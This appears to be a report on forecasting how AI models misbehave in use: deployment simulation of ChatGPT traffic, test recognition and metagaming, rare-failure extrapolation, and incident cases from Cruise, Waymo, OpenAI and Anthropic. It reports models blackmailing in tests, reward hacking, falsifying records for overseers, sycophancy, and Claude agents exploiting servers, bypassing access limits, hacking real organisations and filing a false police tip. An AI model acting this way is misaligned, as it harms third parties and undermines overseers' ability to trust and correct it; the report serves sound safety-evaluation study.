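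The 96% figure is the chance of blackmail once the model is in the test situation, which may be very rare in use, so neither side's argument supports treating it as a forecast. If an agent found both a threat to shut it down and compromising information about the person responsible in one of every ten million tasks, and then resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, there would be about one case per ten million tasks. But the fictional company may be only one of many situations that produce the same behaviour. Estimating the overall rate requires knowing what triggers the behaviour, which cannot be inferred from a single high percentage.

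Existing incident records can't easily supply the missing rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares several general databases and finds that they don't require an entry to specify how an agent failed. The AI Incident Database, which groups public reports of harm from AI, has fields for a system's autonomy and the causes of a failure, but they are optional. A researcher could therefore search thousands of entries without learning whether an agent had pursued a goal of its own, misunderstood an instruction or obeyed a malicious user. Developers' threat reports don't fill this gap, because the investigators who write them look for people who misuse a model, and an agent can deceive a customer who has done nothing wrong.

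## Forecasts of language-model misbehaviour checked against real traffic

A developer already has users' conversations with earlier models, so it can estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave by having that model answer the same messages. The new model should fail at about the rates users will encounter. Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 series and checked their forecasts against the released models' real conversations.

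### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In this method, called deployment simulation, the researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and remove everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model with fixed instructions checks the replies for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast for that kind. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

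Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 how much it rained in Leeds last year. GPT-5.4 would receive that question, along with the earlier conversation, and write an answer that the user never sees. The new model is therefore tested on inputs from real use of the previous model. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

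The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding agent Codex and from other companies' software. The results therefore apply better to ordinary chat than to agents at work. GPT-5 graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

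Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. These revised forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

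### Prompts that had caused failures before

OpenAI already had a test, called "challenging prompts", made up of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Comparing GPT-5.4's results on this test with its behaviour in use directly tests whether failures collected beforehand resemble those that follow. The study has the figures to make this comparison for nine kinds of forbidden content. The last three columns of the table give rates per 100,000 replies.

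| Kind of content | Challenging prompts failed | Forecast from those prompts | Forecast from simulation | Observed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
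| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The raw failure rates on the challenging prompts are far too high to serve as forecasts, because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, that they are "not representative of average production traffic". The relative rates are also wrong, since GPT-5.4 failed the graphic-violence prompts more than twice as often as the sexual-content prompts, but in use its sexual-content failures were eight times as common. Its failure rate on the violence prompts was about 1,200 times the rate of such failures across all real conversations, while for sexual content the ratio was only about 60, so dividing the test rates by a single number could not correct both. Division also cannot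 correct the test rates of zero for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed every prompt but still failed in some real conversations.

To make the comparison fair to the prompts, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category of content, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts to their rates in use. They then used these lines to forecast GPT-5.4's rates in use. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates in six of the nine categories. Its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat the result as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

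A developer may only want to know whether each kind of failure will become more or less common. The researchers could check 27 such changes over the three releases, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the prompts could only predict no change. Without those three, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven.

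On the other 14 changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, about as often as chance. Many of these small changes are probably noise. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the 92% overstates how much they could have trusted any one forecast when it was made.

The simulation predicted the wrong direction for only one of the 13 large changes, and the challenging prompts were also wrong about that one. GPT-5.2 failed fewer of the sexual-content prompts than GPT-5.1, and the simulation also forecast an improvement, but the failure rate in use rose by two-thirds.

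A test set built from past failures can also mislead by counting allowed responses as failures. GPT-5.5 passed 86.8% of the hate prompts, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

### Compared with assuming no change

Prompts that made earlier models misbehave are a fairly weak baseline. The simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, which takes much less work. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would get a result at least this favourable by chance about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

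Four categories show how mixed its performance was. The rates are again per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

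The first row is a success for the simulation, since the tripling of lies about tools could not have been predicted from GPT-5.2 alone. In the third row, the simulation forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth. The scoring rule gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, so a few rows like these determine the result of the comparison. Without fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation would have had the better score.

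The forecast did better where rates had changed. It was closer to the observed rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This difference is partly built into the comparison, since the old rate is bound to be a good prediction when little changes.

Williams and colleagues also report a strong correlation (0.91) between forecast and observed rates over 60 pairs of category and release. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are good, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the observed rates correlate about as well with GPT-5.2's earlier rates (about 0.87) as with the forecasts (about 0.88).

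The researchers have disclosed their mistakes, including a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before they corrected it, the p-value was 0.20. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they registered before the release, had no statistically significant advantage over either rival.

### Calculator hacking

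Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. The researchers know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases. They found calculator hacking when they later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. The researchers regard this as limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour.

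The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about three of every 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect anything that happened at least ten times in 700,000 replies, and its single success with GPT-5.1 doesn't establish that.

The study's worst forecast was of how often GPT-5.4 would do it. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, three times GPT-5.2's rate and 21 times the forecast.

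Such an error could arise because users had begun asking for different things, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the test environment. They also compared this simulation with the original one, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both simulations used the same environment, so any difference between them came from the conversations.

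The largest errors came mostly from the test environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since changed their software. A tester can therefore have almost the right mix of user requests and still get the failure rate badly wrong. Similarly, tests that copied users' clicks would have missed the software failures that depended on a customer's files or operating system.

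The finding that changes in usage mattered less comes from releases of much the same product, a few months apart. The researchers caution against extending it to a model that can do something substantially new, because users would bring it new tasks. Usage and behaviour also drift between releases. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers drew their conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent ones would have worked better.

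### Simulating work with tools

An agent that edits files and runs programs is much harder to replay. Its next step depends on what the last command returned, and the files and websites involved may have changed since. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.4. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they gave a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was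 made without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and was the judge, and a different judge might have noticed more. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones, which is better evidence. But this tests only the environment, and the study has no misbehaviour rates from GPT-5.5's actual use to compare with the forecasts for that model.

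OpenAI has continued to use such simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The card also lists models' recognition of tests as one limitation of its alignment results.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Another advantage of replayed conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. If a model recognises that someone is testing it (called evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result, the test will make it look safer than it is in use.

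Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They searched the reasoning that the model writes before answering for remarks that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched that reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or watched.

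| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

The first column shows that traditional tests are easy to recognise. The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. However, a model that can sort transcripts when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test during the tests of ability, although its copy identified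 nearly all of them as tests.

The 26.8% in the second column comes largely from one test that gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied more than half of the scheming transcripts, and the model mentioned an alignment test in 44% of its runs. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned one. Subject matter probably also contributes to the gap, because ordinary users seldom ask a chatbot to work on a safety evaluation. If they did, the model might make the same remarks in real use.

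None of these figures shows that recognising a test changed what the model did. *AI Testing Should Account for…* (2025), a position paper, uses the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test. It argues that a system which behaves as if it were reasoning strategically poses the same problem for testers, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. To establish that a model resembles those cars, researchers have to compare its behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

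The evidence so far is mixed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study of OpenAI's earlier model o3, cites previous experiments in which remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" affected how often o3 misbehaved. The share of alignment tests in which o3 made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training before any safety training.

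But o3 did not always behave better as it reasoned more about oversight. In one test, the model answered a private survey about its attitude to power and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that could deny it an upgrade. Over the same stage of training, it reasoned more about who might be checking, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want, for example by concluding that they will reward it for obeying a dangerous instruction.

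In a test about falsifying records, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs before safety training and 0.7% afterwards, while metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched. If it had just stopped writing them down, the low rates of metagaming in real and simulated conversations would also be less reassuring.

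Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem. If a model takes real and replayed conversations for tests equally often, any effect of that belief on its behaviour should be about the same in both, and the forecast will still hold. Simulation doesn't help with situations too rare to appear in the replayed conversations, including most of those the scheming tests were written to explore.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

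Because outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public log of messages that volunteers wrote to much older models in 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these messages, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

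Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates covered four orders of magnitude. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at about the rate seen in real use, although users had written those messages well before the model existed. For this failure, at least, the model seems to have mattered more than which users wrote the messages.

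Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably dominate that figure, because the average error they report across all the misalignment categories is only 3.6-fold. The exact size of the gap is therefore unclear, but the cause seems to be that many WildChat conversations are short. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

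Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose most, roughly tripling, when the grader judged whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that tempt a model to misbehave. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97), which was surprising because Petri tests for rare, serious misconduct and WildChat contains a lot of small talk. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chat also behave well when tempted to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that Petri's overall score may depend heavily on ordinary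 faults such as making things up. They don't know which explanation is right. In either case, two tests can rank models similarly while finding quite different failures.

### Failures too rare for the sample

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulations of the size used in the study can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to forecast rarer behaviour by extracting more information from each test prompt.

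A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may succeed on the hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues measured the chance p that a given prompt would draw out the harmful answer, even when that chance was tiny. If users send n prompts with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If half a million prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

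In practice, much of the risk comes from the few most effective prompts, and a larger crowd of users will come up with better ones. Let p(n) be the success rate that only one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assumed that

−log p(n) = K × n^(−k),

where K and k are constants. They estimated these from the ten most effective prompts in a small test and used the formula to extrapolate.

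Suppose −log p(n), in natural logarithms, is 10 for the best prompt in a hundred and 8 for the best in a thousand. The first prompt works about once in 22,000 attempts and the second about once in 3,000. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by 0.8. The best prompt in 10,000 should then work about once in 600 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 170. A developer could learn from a thousand failed attacks that a successful one is likely at a larger scale.

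To check the method, the researchers had Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then compared forecasts made from small samples with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, some as small as 100, 72% were that close. Some of the others missed by far more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts tended to be too high, which is the safer error. They were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

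Most of these figures concern the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained the crucial information, so they had to ask each question 100 to 500 times. The average error in that experiment was only about 1.5-fold.

The small and large samples both came from the same model with the same instructions, so the test and "deployment" differed only in the number of requests, and none of this was a forecast of real use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it. Their method could in principle start from replayed conversations instead of invented ones. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which would oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling.

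### Developers grading their own models

OpenAI built the models in the deployment study, chose the categories, wrote the graders and holds the only copy of the traffic. No outside group appears to have repeated the work, and none could repeat it in full without that traffic. The WildChat comparisons are easier to reproduce, but their check against real use also relies on OpenAI's private figures. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked other companies' models, they used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and they admit that it may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

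Using the same grader before and after release can hide the grader's mistakes. A forecast counts as accurate if the grader flags the same share of replies both times. If the grader overlooks some kind of lie, it will do so both times, and the forecast will still seem correct. Several of the misalignment categories depend on the model's written reasoning to show what it intended, and newer models may reveal less there. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Recorded misbehaviour could therefore fall because the reasoning reveals less, even if the model misbehaves as often, and a simulation would reproduce that fall.

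Few forecasts have been checked so far. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, calling the method experimental and saying that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". It never found out how accurate the forecasts were. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, OpenAI explains that it had changed the simulation too much to compare the forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates.

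The two documents show that such changes can have a large effect. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no statistically significant difference between the two models on harassment. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore have come from changes in how OpenAI measured violations.

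By July the simulation had become more realistic. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. The company forecast that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also promised to prioritise checking such forecasts in future reports.

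## Incidents that testing had not predicted

Developers can check a forecast like OpenAI's only for failures that happen often enough to measure. Some of the most serious failures happen only a few times, and outsiders learn about them from recall notices, investigations and companies' own accounts. Cruise, Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had failures documented well enough to suggest why testing missed them.

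### What a car does after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). She survived with severe injuries.

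The dragging resulted from a feature meant to make crashes safer. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software decided what to do after a collision based on details such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the software classified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over. Cruise found that the same thing could happen whenever a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

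Supervised road tests were unlikely to reveal what the software would do after hitting someone, because a test driver would take control and keep the car stopped before the software could act. Simulation could reproduce the problem once engineers knew what to look for. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating similar situations. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

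Even a rate that low matters across the 950 cars that had the affected software. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in about three years. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles of road tests without such a collision to show that it happened less than once in 10 million miles.

Danger to pedestrians was already a concern. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, investigated Cruise's cars after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But pulling over with someone trapped underneath is a different kind of failure from not giving way. Cruise estimated how rare such an event was only after the crash, which suggests that nobody had thought of it beforehand rather than that engineers had judged it too rare to test.

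Cruise could have prevented the dragging without foreseeing it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. This rule would work even if the software misjudged the collision in a way no tester had imagined.

### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars' software files a recall with the regulator. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it repairs the cars by sending them new software.

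Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it, and a few minutes later another Waymo car did the same. Two human drivers would have been unlikely to repeat a mistake this way, but every car in a fleet can share the same fault.

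Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a recall of the software in 1,212 vehicles because it could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The recall covered versions from before November 2024, six months before the filing. Towed vehicles and closed gates are both ordinary sights, so a wrong prediction about the first and a collision with the second were familiar kinds of failure in less common circumstances.

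The recall of December 2025 is harder to explain as an oversight, because American drivers learn early to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would stop, or begin to stop, and then drive on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a success. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so a rule against getting in the way may have overridden the rule to wait.

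A software update seems to have introduced the fault. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall affected more than 3,000 driving systems running software released from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. American schools reopen around the time of the August release, so even a perfectly representative sample of driving from the weeks before it would have contained few school buses.

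People outside Waymo drew attention to the problem. NHTSA began investigating after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 incidents. Five happened after Waymo had written to reassure the district about its software updates. Either some cars had not yet received the updates or the updates had not fully fixed the problem.

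In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer responded that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars regularly pass school buses illegally, because a pass that could have killed a child stepping into the road does not appear in crash statistics if the car hits nobody.

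In July 2026 Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Avoiding a hazard, like pulling over in the Cruise case, is usually sensible but can be dangerous when something else matters more. Engineers can test two such behaviours separately, find that both work, and still not know which will take priority when they conflict.

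### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

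OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company had run on a new version of its model. Standard sets of questions measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare how they rated the replies, which version they preferred and how they used it. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model.

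An A/B test comes close to the operational testing that Frankl and colleagues describe, since real users bring their own requests. OpenAI's test failed because it measured the wrong thing. If someone describes a reckless plan, receives enthusiastic praise and clicks the thumbs-up button, the reply counts in the new model's favour. An average rating can also hide serious harm, because it may still go up if 95 users in 100 slightly prefer the new version while it encourages the other five to do something dangerous.

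OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same sort of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would look like an improvement by that measure.

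Some of OpenAI's expert testers had spent time talking to the model and reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and a week later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

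OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI promised to add such tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to offer some new versions to volunteers first and to announce even small updates.

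OpenAI also wrote that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The same flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone polishing a cover letter, so a failure can become more severe without any change in the model.

### Tests on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers failures that occurred during tests but affected people outside the company. According to Park's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail came from ordinary tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms.

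| What Claude did | Example |
|---|---|
| Used a flaw in a website's software to run commands | A university's online tool returned an error, so Claude extracted code from the server and exploited a flaw to run its calculation there |
| Submitted a form that it should not have | Claude sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder |
| Got round a restriction on data | Claude found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly |
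| Got round a limit on its browsing tool | Claude used free link-shortening services to avoid a limit on the length of web addresses |

In most of these cases, Claude could not complete the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic reports that the practical effects were minimal. In one of the more embarrassing cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

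Anthropic tested its models on the live internet because a search for obscure information is hard to simulate with saved pages. Other developers also run these tests online, so scores from offline tests would have been hard to compare with theirs. But the tests measured whether the model could complete the tasks, and a correct answer can look the same whether Claude worked it out legitimately or exploited a university's server. Anthropic found most of the cases later, in a review of test records that began in July 2026.

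That review began with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. An outside partner had misconfigured some of them, and Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. To check whether Claude would have behaved differently if it had known the targets were real, Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make that clearer and gave it to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

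The October cases are less reassuring, because customers do ask agents to search the web and fill in forms. Anthropic also found some of these behaviours in its staff's everyday use of Claude. The company thinks clearer instructions about what the model could do might have prevented some of the failures, but it accepts that people give models vague tasks every day.

These cases are evidence of what agents can do in use, but not of how often they do it. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, so it has a good chance of seeing behaviour that a customer who sets the task once would almost certainly not see. Estimating the rate in use would require knowing how many runs Anthropic searched and how many similar tasks customers set.

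Developers had long known about this kind of failure. Training can reward a model for exploiting loopholes, as with the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and Anthropic already had procedures for finding and removing such rewards. But Anthropic had not anticipated how this behavior would affect real websites during routine tests. It has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring are adequate. This protects other people's websites but makes the tests less like real use.

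### Producing a failure and recognising it

A test can miss a failure either because the necessary situation never arises or because nobody recognises what happened as a failure. The Cruise crash seems to be an example of a situation that never arose in testing. But OpenAI's A/B test must have produced many sycophantic replies, and Anthropic's tests produced the actions it later reported. Both companies needed a better way to tell good behaviour from bad. More realistic inputs would have helped them little, because real people were already using GPT-4o and Claude was already on the real internet.

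Waymo's school-bus failures could belong in either group, depending on whether the tests included too few buses or ended too early. The right repair depends on which it was, because adding more buses won't help if every test ends when the car stops.

Other people's behaviour contributed to several of these failures. The Cruise crash began with another driver's collision, and one of Waymo's failures began with a truck being towed in an unusual way. Users' approval helped to train GPT-4o and then made the resulting model look good. Testers who treat other people's behaviour as fixed can miss such failures.

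Only OpenAI's account describes a warning before release that the company considered and overrode. Information can also get lost after a failure begins. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. External investigators hired by Cruise blamed the company's poor handling of the aftermath on bad leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

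The cause an investigator names also depends on what they hope to change. In its recall, Cruise identified the software that chose the car's response after a collision as the cause, and updated it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* notes that the car had already lost track of the pedestrian after another vehicle hit her, and that it failed to detect the dragging even though her legs were partly in a camera's view. It also argues that keeping a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. All these explanations can be correct, so a tally of causes across case reports would depend partly on who wrote the reports.

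None of these cases fits well with the excuse that the failure was known but too rare to worry about. Cruise calculated the failure rate only after someone was hurt, Waymo's cars passed school buses repeatedly, and OpenAI had not measured sycophancy. Anthropic's tests captured rare behaviour, but the company had to go back through the records to find it.

### Selection bias in case reports

These cases are well known because testing failed to prevent them. A failure that testers found and engineers repaired before release usually leads to no recall notice or news story, and one that testers predicted correctly is less likely to prompt a public explanation. We therefore can't tell from case reports how often testing works. Suppose one company's product has 1,000 dangerous faults and its testers find 990, while another's has 20 and its testers find ten. If every remaining fault causes one incident,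 both companies will have ten incidents, although the first company's testers caught 99% of the faults and the second's caught half.

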